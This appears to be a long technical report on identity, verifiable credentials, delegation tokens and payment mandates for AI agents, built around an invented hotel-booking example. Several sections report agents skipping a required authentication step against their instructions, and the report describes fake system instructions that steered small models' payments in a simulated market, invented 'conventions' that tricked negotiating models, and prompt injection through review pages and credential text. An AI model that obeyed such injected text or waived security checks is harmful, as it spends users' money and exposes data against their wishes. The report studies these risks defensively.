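When the software company updates the hotel's agent from 2.3.0 to 2.4.0, the domain and the server certificate stay the same. The agent gets a new ANS name, a new identity certificate and a new log entry that points back to the old one. The hotel can therefore keep its reputation across versions, while a cautious partner can see that it is dealing with a version it has not tested. Going back to the old software also requires a new version number, such as 2.4.1.

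Old and new versions can be active at the same time. The April draft sets no deadline for retiring the old one, whereas GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* describes a grace period of 24 to 72 hours before automatic revocation. A short period limits how long a faulty version stays in use, but it gives the hotel's partners little time to test the replacement.

All this depends on operators reporting changes that nobody else can see. A one-sentence edit to the system prompt may change how an agent behaves, and the rules require a new registration for it. The ANS software tools reduce registration to a single command, but an operator may still skip it, particularly if a new version would prompt customers to rerun their tests.

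### Names that do not depend on the host

In *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (January 2026), Rodriguez objects to using an agent's web address as its identity. If a company moves its invoice agent to another cloud provider and the address changes, every program that used the old address stops working, and auditors may not know whether both addresses belonged to the same agent. Rodriguez therefore proposes separating an agent's name from its location.

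The hotel's agent might be called `agent://hotelaurora.example/booking/room/agent_01h...`. The name starts with the organisation that vouches for the agent, continues with the kind of work it does, and ends with a unique string. To find the agent, the travel agent hashes the organisation and the kind of work into a lookup key and sends the key to a distributed hash table, a directory spread over many computers with no central server. The directory returns the agent's current address and a token in which the hotel states what the agent does. The travel agent checks the token with a public key from the hotel's website. If the agent's address changes, the hotel updates the directory and the name stays the same.

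The difference from ANS is smaller than this suggests. An ANS name also survives a move, because the hotel can point its domain to a new server. Both names normally depend on a domain, so neither survives if the hotel has to give its domain up. They differ mainly when the agent itself changes:

| Change | ANS name | Rodriguez's name |
|---|---|---|
| New cloud provider, same domain | Unchanged | Unchanged |
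| New model or instructions | New version number | Unchanged |
| Different kind of work | New version number | New path and new unique string |
| New domain | New name | New name |

An ANS name is more informative for a hotel checking whether it tested this version of the travel agent last week. Rodriguez's name makes it easier to search by kind of work, because each agent's record also appears under broader headings. A search for "booking" at Hotel Aurora would find the room-booking agent. But each search covers only one organisation, so to find any free hotel in Lisbon, the travel agent would need to know the hotels' domains already and search them one by one. The token is also a self-declaration, since the hotel is vouching for its own agent.

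Rodriguez found that the scheme could describe all 369 tools in a sample from five agent frameworks without giving any two the same name. In a simulation with 10,000 registrations, searches returned exactly the agents they should have. These results are good evidence that the naming rules are consistent, but weak evidence of how the scheme would perform on a real network, where computers fail and some participants lie.

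Another proposal, *Agent Name System (ANS)* (Song and Yuan, 2026), has the same initials as the Agent Name Service and uses the same `agent://` prefix as Rodriguez's proposal, but its names lead to an agent's cryptographic identity rather than a host. The draft lapsed in September 2026. *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)* (Nemethi, 2026), published that month, proposes a DNS record that gives the agent's address and a way for the agent to prove that it holds a key.

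### Who uses them

Companies have been quicker to endorse A2A than to publish cards that work. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) reports that a search of a catalogue of 22,341 entries found 65 public Agent Cards. A client following the specification could read only ten of them. Common mistakes included writing the capabilities as a list or putting the card in the wrong place. API Evangelist blames the lack of feedback, because a company that publishes a faulty card gets no error message. The search could not count agents that companies use internally, so A2A may be much more common than these figures suggest. But the travel agent is looking for a stranger's public card and would rarely find one.

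ANS is at an earlier stage. On 23 June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced its "intent to launch" the project, which now has a steering committee and software libraries in Go, Rust and Java. Its home page still describes the specifications as "drafts under active development". The April draft is an independent submission to the IETF, unlike the draft on agent authentication by Kasselman and colleagues, which a working group has adopted. Two people had starred GoDaddy's example implementation by mid-June, five weeks after its creation, according to ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software.

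GoDaddy runs a working registry and a public log. It also sells domains and issues server certificates for the agents it registers. Courtney and colleagues recognise the risk of one company running both the authority and the log. They want several competing authorities, but those are still future work, so for now an agent that uses the registry depends heavily on GoDaddy.

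## Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials: an experiment with agents that check each other

An ANS name works only as long as the hotel keeps its domain, and for now it also depends on GoDaddy's registry. A decentralised identifier (DID) can work without either. Its owner creates it from a key pair and proves control of it with the private key. A verifiable credential (VC) is a credential about the owner of a DID, who keeps it and can show it to anyone. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published its DID standard in 2022 and version 2.0 of its VC standard in 2025.

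The zero-trust framework by Ken Huang and his colleagues relies on both decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025), Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin tested whether agents built on language models could use these identifiers and credentials to check each other.

### Identifiers, documents, credentials and presentations

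Suppose the hotel's agent has the DID `did:example:aurora7f3k`. Anyone can use this to look up the DID document, a short file with the agent's current public key, the ways it can authenticate, and the address where it takes requests. Many systems keep these files on a distributed ledger, a database that several organisations run together so that no single one can quietly change it. The hotel can replace the key by updating the document, without asking a certificate issuer, and the DID stays the same.

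The DID document doesn't have to contain the hotel's name, and nobody checks the name if it does. By itself, a DID only lets the travel agent recognise a party it has dealt with before. Facts about the hotel have to come from VCs. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives regulators and model auditors as examples of possible issuers. An agent keeps its VCs in a digital wallet and shows them to a partner in a verifiable presentation, which it signs itself.

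Here are invented examples for the hotel's agent:

| Item | Who makes it | Where it is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DID | The company that runs the agent | In messages and credentials | `did:example:aurora7f3k` |
| DID document | The same company | On the ledger | A public key and an address for requests |
| VC | An issuer, here a hotel association | In the agent's wallet | "This agent takes bookings for Hotel Aurora", valid until 31 December |
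| Presentation | The agent, anew for each partner | In a message to that partner | The VC, with the agent's own signature added |

A ledger is optional. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues note that the Agent Network Protocol, a rival to A2A, keeps DID documents on ordinary web servers. This is simpler to run, but it makes the hotel depend on a web address again.

Several groups are adapting these standards for agents. Otsuka and colleagues describe MCP-I, which brings DIDs and VCs to agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools. MCP-I's developers gave it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body, in March 2026. A draft called did:trail defines separate kinds of DID for organisations and for agents. The company Indicio already sells a service that issues VCs to agents.

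### How the two agents check each other

Suppose a travel trade association has issued the travel agent a VC, which vouches that a licensed travel company runs it. The hotel's agent can check this in eight steps:

1. The hotel's agent sends a new random number, called a challenge, and asks for proof that a licensed company runs the travel agent.
2. The travel agent's software puts the association's VC into a presentation, adds the challenge and the hotel agent's DID, and signs the whole thing with its private key.
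3. The hotel's software checks that the presentation contains the challenge it just sent and its own DID. Without the DID, a fraudulent hotel could forward the challenge to the travel agent, collect the signed answer and use it to pose as the travel agent.
4. It looks up the travel agent's DID, takes the public key from the DID document, and checks the signature on the presentation.
5. It checks that the VC is about this same DID. Without this step, any agent could present a VC that it had copied from another.
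6. It looks up the association's DID and uses the public key it finds there to check the association's signature on the VC.
7. It checks that the association is on its list of issuers that it accepts for this kind of claim.
8. It checks that the VC has not expired and that the association has not revoked it.

The two agents then swap roles, and the travel agent sends its own challenge. After both checks, their software has to tie the rest of the conversation to the same keys, or an intruder could take over.

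None of these steps needs a language model. Most are arithmetic or lookups, and even step 7 only compares a name with a list. Somebody has to draw up that list, and Rodriguez Garzon and his co-authors don't specify how, which a later section discusses.

### Showing part of a credential

A VC often contains more than a partner needs. Suppose an insurer has issued the travel company a VC that gives the company's name and annual turnover and confirms that it has cover against insolvency. The hotel only needs to know about the cover. If the travel agent deleted the turnover, the insurer's signature would no longer match the VC's contents.

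Selective disclosure solves this problem, and a common method uses hashes. For each claim, the insurer's software generates a long random number and hashes it together with the claim. The insurer signs the list of hashes instead of the claims. The travel agent then sends the hotel the signed list, the claim about insolvency cover, and the random number for that claim. The hotel's software hashes the claim and the number together and checks that the result is on the list. The hotel learns nothing about the turnover. If the claims were hashed without random numbers, the hotel could find the turnover by hashing plausible figures until one matched.

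With this method, the travel agent shows the same list and signature every time, so two hotels that compare what they received can tell that they dealt with the same agent. Other signature schemes let the holder produce a different-looking proof for each partner. But the agent would also need a separate DID for each hotel, because hotels could otherwise recognise it by its DID. This privacy matters more to Alice than to the travel company, which presumably wants hotels to recognise it.

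The holder also chooses which VCs to show, so it can withhold a damaging one. Chan and his co-authors wanted an agent's ID to include earlier incidents, but an agent that carries its own records has an incentive to leave those out. A hotel can therefore demand a recent VC in which an issuer confirms that it knows of no incidents. An agent with a bad record could not get one from an honest issuer.

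### Withdrawing a credential

The hotel's agent can check a VC without contacting the issuer, which is one of the main attractions of VCs but makes revocation hard. If the trade association expels the travel company, the VC that the travel agent already holds doesn't change, and the association's signature on it remains valid.

The hotel's agent could ask the association about every VC it receives. The answers would be up to date, but the association would learn which hotels the travel agent deals with, and no hotel could finish its checks while the association's server was down.

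The association could instead issue VCs that expire after an hour, like the short-lived credentials in the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. This works well within a company, where the issuer is always available, but a trade association would have to run a service that reissued a VC to every member's agent every hour.

A W3C standard offers a compromise called a status list. The issuer signs and publishes a long row of ones and zeros. Each VC has a position in the row, and a one at that position means the issuer has revoked that VC. The hotel's agent downloads the whole row, so the issuer can't tell which VC the agent is checking. The row must have at least 131,072 positions (16 kilobytes before compression), so that even a download from a small issuer reveals little.

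The hotel's agent can save the list and reuse it, but a saved copy goes out of date. If the agent downloads the list at 10:00 and the association revokes the travel agent's VC at 10:05, the hotel's agent will still accept a booking at 10:30. The hotel can shorten the gap by downloading the list more often, but it then relies more on the association's server. An hour-old list is probably good enough for a booking of one room, but the hotel should download a new one before accepting a booking for two hundred.

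If a thief steals the travel company's private key, the company can put a new key in its DID document, and the thief's signatures will then fail for anyone who looks up the current version. But anyone with the private key can update the document, so the thief could put in his own key first and lock the company out. If the document names a deputy, the company may be able to regain control of it. Otherwise, the company has no issuer to appeal to.

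### The Berlin prototype

Rodriguez Garzon and his co-authors built two trust domains, each with two agents, one of which only issued credentials. They used different toolkits, LangChain for one domain and AutoGen for the other, because agents from different organisations will probably not use the same software. They kept the DID documents on a test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia, which neither domain controlled.

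The agents used two kinds of VC. A basic credential shows little more than that its holder is an agent. The program that starts a domain's agents, called the orchestrator, issues one to each new agent. Only agents in the same domain can get the orchestrator's public key, so agents in other domains can't check a basic credential. A rich credential can contain the agent's role, capabilities or permissions, and agents in other domains can check it if they accept the issuer.

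A new agent started with a basic credential and requested a rich one from its domain's issuing agent. The two first authenticated each other, the new agent with its basic credential and the issuing agent with its own rich credential. Agents from the two domains could then use their rich credentials to authenticate each other over A2A.

Language models cannot reliably compute signatures, so the researchers gave them software tools for signing and checking. But the model decided which tool to use and when, and it passed the credentials between the tools and the other agent, following only a system prompt that described the steps in ordinary English. The researchers chose this design because they wanted agents to judge claims in free text, images or audio, so that two organisations would not have to agree on a fixed format first. They also wanted a model to be able to adapt the procedure, for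 example by authenticating only one side where that was enough.

They tested three tasks:

| Task | Toolkit | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate each other within a domain, then issue a rich credential | LangChain | 100 |
| The same | AutoGen | 100 |
| Authenticate each other across domains, with rich credentials already issued | Both, over A2A | 10 |

The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The paper mentions five models but names only these four. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero.

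### How the agents failed

GPT-4.1 completed the AutoGen and cross-domain tasks in nearly every run but had a low completion rate on the LangChain task. The two domains' system prompts were almost identical. The researchers attribute the difference partly to how each toolkit gave the model its tools, so the results reflect the surrounding software as much as the model. There were also only ten cross-domain runs, and a model that failed a quarter of the time would still complete all ten about 6% of the time.

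Many failures were lapses of memory or attention. Some agents forgot data they had received, then asked for it again incorrectly. Others authenticated each other and then waited forever for more data instead of moving on to the credential. Sometimes the two agents disagreed about which step they had reached.

In several runs, a model altered a credential while passing it along, by dropping a required field or misspelling an attribute, so the signature check failed. These failures were inconvenient but safe. Some agents then encouraged their partner to try again, without having been told to. A few other failures occurred because the checking software couldn't retrieve the definitions of the credential's fields from the web.

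In a more serious failure, which happened in one run, the agent asking for a credential and the agent checking it agreed that authentication in one direction was enough, although the prompt required both. The issuing agent then handed over the credential. The cryptography worked correctly, but the agents didn't use all of it.

One case is too few to estimate how often this would happen. The agents were also all trying to follow their instructions, and the paper reports no test with a forged, expired or revoked credential. A fraudster's agent would argue for skipping a check. It could plausibly say, "Our server is down, and your guest needs the room tonight," and a model with the power to waive the check might accept that excuse.

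### Taking the protocol away from the model

Rodriguez Garzon and his co-authors call the practical use of their design "at least questionable". They plan to move credential exchange into deterministic code, which performs the same steps in the same order every time. The model would still start conversations, decide which credentials to share under a privacy policy, and interpret the claims that other agents present.

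This should fix most of the failures in the experiment. Ordinary code spells field names correctly, keeps track of which step it has reached, and runs its checks whatever another agent says. It would also be faster and cheaper. Running the software and looking up DIDs took less than 1% of the total time, and the agents spent most of the rest waiting for language models. The models also had to read and rewrite each credential several times, which used many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

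Kasselman and colleagues also keep credentials away from the model, but they do so because credentials can leak. Leaks matter less with VCs, because a thief who copies one also needs the holder's private key to use it. The Berlin agents' problem was that the model could change the VC or fail to ask for it.

The researchers limit their conclusion to designs in which the language model alone runs the security procedure. They present the prototype as evidence that the approach is technically feasible, and warn that the timings depend on how quickly OpenAI's servers responded during the tests. The models they tested are now several generations old. Newer ones would probably lose track of the procedure less often, but they could still decide to skip a step. *AgentDID* (Xu and Liu, 2026) proposes a related design and reports that it can handle large numbers of agents, but that result does not show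 whether a model follows the procedure.

Letting the model interpret claims also creates a risk of prompt injection that better code can't remove. Suppose a VC contains the free-text claim "long-standing partner, no further checks needed". The signature proves that the issuer signed those words, but the issuer may have copied them from the travel company's application, and the hotel's model might treat them as an instruction. A fixed list of fields gives an attacker much less room to do this, though the two organisations have to agree on the fields.

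### A market full of false claims

Checking credentials is useful only if agents act on the result. An agent that believes any seller claiming to be certified gains nothing from a system of signatures. To test how easily agents believe such claims, Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which some agents bought things for customers and others sold them for businesses (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*).

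The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in the other. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses, with 33 customers and 99 businesses in the smaller market and 100 customers and 300 businesses in the larger. Agents could search, send and receive messages, make offers, and pay, but they had no way to verify a claim.

Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music or a contractor whose crew had passed background checks. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If the items cost $20 on average and the agent met every requirement for $18, the customer gained $22 (the $40 value minus the $18 price). If the restaurant turned out to have no live music, the customer lost $18. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

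The agents were fairly good at ordinary shopping. With a realistic search tool, the leading commercial models did better than they would have by picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When the researchers gave them the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

In the manipulation tests, some businesses added false text to their descriptions. One restaurant claimed to be "Michelin Guide featured", nominated for a James Beard award and certified organic. Others invented reviews, warned of food poisoning at competitors, or inserted fake system instructions for agents to choose them.

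GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted manipulation. They typically gave the dishonest business less than one payment out of a possible three, and Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune. (Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a blog post about the same study, attributes this last result to Sonnet 4.) The small open models GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B paid the dishonest business more when it had fake awards or reviews. Fake system instructions worked even better, and often led these two models and GPT-4o to send it every payment.

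The experiment can't show that good models can spot a false credential. The researchers told the buyers' agents to meet the customer's requirements at the lowest price, and a Michelin listing was not a requirement, so an agent that ignored every award, true or false, would have done just as well. The background checks for contractors would make a better test, because the customer does care about those. In the experiment, an agent could only ask the contractor about its checks. The researchers could instead give one contractor a signed VC for its checks, let another make the same claim without one, and see which one the agents hire.

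Every model also strongly preferred the first offer it received, chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A hotel with real credentials that insists on full mutual authentication before making an offer could therefore lose the booking to one that skips it.

The buyer's software could prevent this by checking credentials first and showing the model only offers from sellers with a VC from an accepted issuer. The model would also have fewer sellers to consider, which seems to help. When the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

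### Tests on newer models

Members of the same team later looked for false claims that better models would accept. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 negotiating tactics. They tested the tactics in a market with one buyer and one seller of coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4, so selling for less was worse than not selling.

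In 1,000 rounds without the tactics, GPT-5.1 never sold at a loss. When the buyer used them, GPT-5.1 sold at a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. The models resisted familiar appeals to authority but sometimes accepted rules the buyer had made up, such as a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that capped the price of a bean at $2. The researchers suggest that training had prepared the models for familiar tactics but not for unusual ones.

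A loss rate of 0.5% is low, but an attacker can try thousands of tactics with little effort and keep the ones that work. A model judges a claimed convention by how plausible it sounds. Software with a list of accepted issuers would reject the convention however plausible it sounded, because no issuer on the list had signed it.

An agent can get a bad deal for its user even when the other party is honest and fully verified. In Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, agents negotiated the price of a product or the time of a meeting for a user. The benchmark scores each deal from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst result for the user that both sides could still accept. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash closed almost every sale, but at prices that scored close to 0. Telling the agents to advocate for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 in the sales and 0.21 in the scheduling,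 more than any other model's. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) tries to train small models to negotiate better for a user, using these two tasks and four other kinds of negotiation.

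## Proving on whose authority an agent acts: delegation tokens and payment mandates

A verifiable credential can show the hotel's agent that a licensed company runs the travel agent, but not that Alice asked for a room. Delegation means giving an agent part of one's authority, and Alice needs to do this in a form that a stranger's software can check.

### OAuth and OpenID Connect

OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one application limited access to her account at another. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of an online calendar that reads a user's itinerary from an airline. The user logs in at the airline's site and agrees to let the calendar see her flights. The airline then gives the calendar an access token, a string that grants only the access she approved. The calendar never receives her password and can keep reading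 the itinerary while she is offline.

OpenID Connect adds login to OAuth. An OpenID provider, such as Google, checks who the user is and signs an ID token containing facts about her. Other websites can verify the token. A "Sign in with Google" button works this way.

These standards solve only part of Alice's problem. She has no account at the hotel for the travel agent to use. Her ID token would show that she logged in, but not that she wanted a room. An access token usually grants a broad permission such as "read itinerary" and doesn't specify a price or a deadline.

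She could give the model her card number and tell it the budget. South and colleagues advise against this, because the budget would then depend entirely on the model following her instruction, and a prompt injection could override it.

### Three linked tokens

South and colleagues propose adding two tokens to the existing ID token:

| Token | Where it comes from | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
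| User's ID token | The OpenID provider signs it when Alice logs in | Facts about Alice |
| Agent-ID token | Alice, or software acting for her, registers the agent with the provider | An identifier for the travel agent, and possibly its capabilities and limits |
| Delegation token | Alice signs it | Hashes of the other two tokens, what the agent may do, and when the permission expires |

The hashes tie Alice's permission to one user and one agent. If someone attached her delegation token to another agent, the hash of that agent's token would not match. The delegation token can also include an address where the hotel can check whether Alice has withdrawn it.

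An agent's token should list what the agent is unable to do, because a service may otherwise treat the agent as able to do whatever its user can. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine site with the doctor's own login. The site gives the agent a patient's whole file, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent can only read text, so it bases its diagnosis on the rest of the file and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the site had been told that the agent could not process video, it could have asked a person to watch the assessment.

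In this design, the OpenID provider takes part in every login, so it can see which services Alice's agents use. South and colleagues acknowledge that verifiable credentials would avoid this privacy problem, but prefer to start with OpenID Connect because so much software already supports it.

### From a sentence to an enforceable limit

Suppose Alice finds 300 euros too little for Lisbon and types, "Book us two nights somewhere nice, 400 all in, before Friday." Ordinary software can't enforce this sentence. A language model can act on it, but South and colleagues think models interpret such instructions too unreliably to be the only safeguard. In their solution, the user writes her limits in plain language, a model translates them into a structured rule, and the user corrects and approves the rule before it takes effect.

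Alice's rule might allow one hotel booking in Lisbon for no more than 400 euros including taxes, and expire at midnight on Thursday. She should read it carefully, because "before Friday" could refer to the booking or the stay, and "400 all in" might or might not include the city tax. The rule leaves out "somewhere nice" because no software can check it, though the travel agent can still use it as guidance.

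South and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can reach, such as particular files, accounts or websites, rather than relying on a description of its task. Software can easily make a folder read-only, but a task like "draft a financial report" could involve almost anything. An agent tricked by a web page still can't open a folder that its limits exclude.

The translation is the weak point. Users may approve a rule without noticing a subtle error, particularly when the rule is long. An attacker might also use prompt injection to make the model write a broader rule than the user asked for. South and colleagues did not test their proposed framework, and they left to future work how reliably models translate users' limits into rules.

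### A chain of permissions

The travel agent may not make the booking itself. Suppose it picks Hotel Aurora and hands the job to a specialist booking agent that another company runs. South and colleagues suggest that the second agent reply with its own structured version of the limits, which the first agent or the user then approves. Signatures can turn this into a chain that the hotel can check. Here is an invented one, built on their delegation token:

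| | Alice's permission | Travel agent's permission | Booking agent's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose key signs it | Alice's | The travel agent's | The booking agent's |
| Who may use it | The travel agent, identified by its public key | The booking agent, identified by its public key | – |
| Hotel | Any one hotel in Lisbon | Hotel Aurora | Hotel Aurora |
| Amount | At most 400 euros | At most 350 euros | 340 euros |
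| Time | Until midnight on Thursday | Until 18:00 on Wednesday | Tuesday, 11:20 |
| Passing it on | Once | Not allowed | – |
| Hash included | Alice's ID token and the Agent-ID token | Alice's permission | The travel agent's permission |

Each signature covers everything in its column, including the hash. The booking agent sends the hotel all three documents, and the hotel's software checks them as follows:

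1. It checks Alice's signature with her public key, which her OpenID provider vouches for.
2. It checks that the key that signed the travel agent's permission is the one in Alice's permission, and that the hash in the travel agent's permission matches Alice's.
3. It checks the booking agent's signature and hash in the same way. The request must also contain a new random number from the hotel's agent.
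4. It checks that nobody has withdrawn either permission and that Alice allowed the travel agent to pass hers on.
5. It compares the request with the limits in both permissions.

The booking agent may make only those bookings that both Alice's permission and the travel agent's permission allow. Its price limit is therefore 350, the lower of 400 and 350. Adding another permission to the chain can rule out more bookings but cannot allow new ones.

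Without this rule, the travel agent, or anyone who had tricked it, could get around Alice's limit by creating a helper and giving it permission to spend 4,000 euros.

Suppose the booking agent asks for a room at 450 euros. The hotel's software rejects the request because the booking agent's limit is 350. If the booking agent changes 350 to 450 in its permission, the travel agent's signature no longer matches. If the travel agent signs a new permission for 450 euros, the signature is valid, but the request still exceeds Alice's limit of 400. Only Alice can authorise the booking, by signing a new permission. For a room at 380 euros, the travel agent could raise the booking agent's limit without asking Alice, because she has already allowed that much.

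Shrinking permissions alone do not prevent overspending. The travel agent could let two booking agents spend up to 350 euros each, and each could book a room at a different hotel. Both hotels would see a valid chain, but Alice would pay up to 700 euros for two rooms. Neither hotel can track the total, so someone else has to. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system in which an agent must reserve an amount against both a per-transaction limit and a total limit before it receives a single-use credential for the purchase.

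The chain also relies on the hotel to enforce Alice's spending limit, which a dishonest hotel could ignore by charging 450 euros. Even an honest hotel learns that Alice's agent can pay up to 350 euros, and could use that when setting a price. Both problems are smaller if somebody on the payment side checks the amount.

### Payment mandates in AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed statements of what the user has authorised. Version 0.1, which Google published in September 2025, had separate mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment, as *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, dates from April 2026 and has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay and to whom.

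In AP2's terms, the travel agent is the shopping agent and the hotel is the merchant. AP2 also defines a credential provider, a payment processor and a "trusted surface". The credential provider, perhaps Alice's bank, supplies a token that the agent uses to pay. The trusted surface is a screen on which Alice sees and approves a mandate. No language model may run this screen, because a manipulated model could show her one thing and have her sign another.

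If Alice is present, the hotel first signs a checkout with the room, dates and price. The travel agent prepares both mandates, the trusted surface shows them to her, and she approves them, for example with a fingerprint. Each mandate contains a hash of the hotel's signed checkout, so nobody can use her approval for a different room or price.

If she is away, she signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain limits instead of a particular purchase. The travel agent later signs "closed" mandates for the room it has found:

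| Document | Who signs it | Contents for Alice's booking | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Alice | Acceptable rooms and hotels; the travel agent's public key | The hotel |
| Open Payment Mandate | Alice | At most 400 euros, before Friday; the travel agent's public key | The credential provider, card network and processor |
| Checkout | The hotel | The room, the dates and a price of 340 euros | The hotel compares it with the closed mandate |
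| Closed Checkout Mandate | The travel agent | The hash of the checkout | The hotel |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The travel agent | The same hash, the hotel's name and 340 euros | The credential provider, card network and processor |

A 450-euro booking fails at a different point here than in the invented chain. The hotel checks only that the room and the hotel are acceptable. The credential provider compares the price with Alice's 400-euro limit and refuses to issue a payment token, so the hotel doesn't get paid. The hotel doesn't need to know Alice's limit.

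Software enforces a limit even when the limit is wrong. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the limit for one purchase as a whole number of cents, so Alice's would be 40000, but its example for that field is 100.50. The field for a total budget seems to use whole dollars or euros, so a developer who entered cents there could make Alice's budget a hundred times too large.

Under AP2, the agent can buy only items from a list of product codes that the user has approved. This works well for a pair of shoes in two acceptable colours, but less well for booking a room at a hotel the user hasn't heard of, because she rarely knows the room's code. If the mandate is too vague, the merchant can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase herself.

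AP2 also does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. The specification describes this as conceptually possible but out of scope, so supporting the booking agent and its 350-euro limit would require an addition to the protocol.

Even the signature on an open mandate may not be Alice's. AP2 lets a trusted agent provider sign with its own key on the user's behalf. If the travel company did this, the hotel would have proof only that the company claims Alice agreed. That may be enough if the company is reputable, but it is weaker evidence than a signature made with a key on Alice's phone.

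The rule against reusing a permission has a similar weakness. AP2 forbids a shopping agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. A manipulated agent might break that rule, so someone else has to check. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2 version 0.2, lists as a requirement that the parties verifying mandates reject any that an agent has already used.

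Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to study, so they built their own.

### FIDO and the card companies

In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords with key pairs. FIDO's work is therefore more a continuation of AP2 than a rival. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a new working group on authentication for agents and said its existing payments group would write specifications for purchases by agents.

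The authentication group has the broader task. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair it. The group wants to let users have an agent log in for them without giving it their password, and to let services distinguish the user's actions from the agent's. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the specifications as still in development, and none seems to have come out yet. For now, developers have to work from AP2 version 0.2.

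The payments group is also building on Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 defines how users give consent and how companies pass it on, while Verifiable Intent provides evidence of that consent. A bank could check the evidence without trusting the agent company's own logs. AP2 and Verifiable Intent overlap a good deal, since AP2's mandates are also signed evidence.

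Mastercard has used Verifiable Intent in a live purchase. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that an agent bought a cup of coffee under instructions a customer had given in advance. In a separate pilot in Singapore, an agent bought digital services within limits a business had set, using a Mastercard product that enforces such limits at the point of payment. These trials show that the systems can complete a purchase, but neither Mastercard nor Antom reported how often they would block a bad one.

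Other companies are working on the same problem, including American Express, which published a framework called Intent Intelligence in October 2026. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* explains that the customer approves her instructions and the card issuer receives them before the agent buys anything. The issuer can then limit the agent's payment credential to those instructions. The framework has no live integrations yet, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has asked for feedback on its own draft framework. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that it would let the companies involved in a card payment access information about what the consumer authorised the agent to do. American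 Express is working with EMVCo, so these projects could still converge, but a hotel that wanted to support agents today would have to guess which format will be widely adopted.

### Valid authority in the wrong hands

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its real authority for their own ends. Suppose the travel agent, which has Alice's permission to spend up to 400 euros, reads a page of hotel reviews. Someone has hidden a message to agents on the page, saying that Hotel Miramar's "premium package" at 395 euros is the only safe choice, and the agent books it. Every check succeeds because Alice's permission is genuine and has not expired, and the price is below her limit, but the booking serves whoever wrote the hidden message. Alice could withdraw her permission, but she would first have to notice that something was wrong.

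The hotel's agent can be a confused deputy too. If it has access to the whole guest list, a stranger's agent might persuade it to reveal who is staying there tonight. A good remedy is for the hotel's agent to look up bookings with the permissions of whoever is asking, instead of its own. The database would then return only the asker's own booking, however persuasive the request was.

The same remedy doesn't work for the travel agent, because it is supposed to use Alice's permission. Its mistake is about what Alice wants. A language model receives her instructions and the review page as text in the same conversation and can't always tell which words have her authority.

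In their security document, quoted in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), AP2's designers call preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and treat every agent as a potential attacker. They rely on the limits in open mandates to contain the damage. If Alice's mandate is for 400 euros and a single booking, a manipulated agent can't spend more than that. Narrowing permissions at each step limits the damage further, because someone who manipulates the booking agent can spend at most 350 euros, and only on a room at Hotel Aurora.

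But a limit helps only if somebody sets it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* found that Google's sample software for purchases without the user present filled in an amount range and a list of allowed payees, but the sample for purchases with the user present left both empty. This matters because developers often build on samples.

Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of the five types of deployment they considered. They carried out attacks covering all eight on their test system. They conclude that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase is what the user wanted, because an attacker can influence the agent before anyone signs. Their tests show that such attacks are possible, but not how common or successful they would be in practice, because the researchers built the test system themselves.

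### Approving each purchase or setting limits in advance

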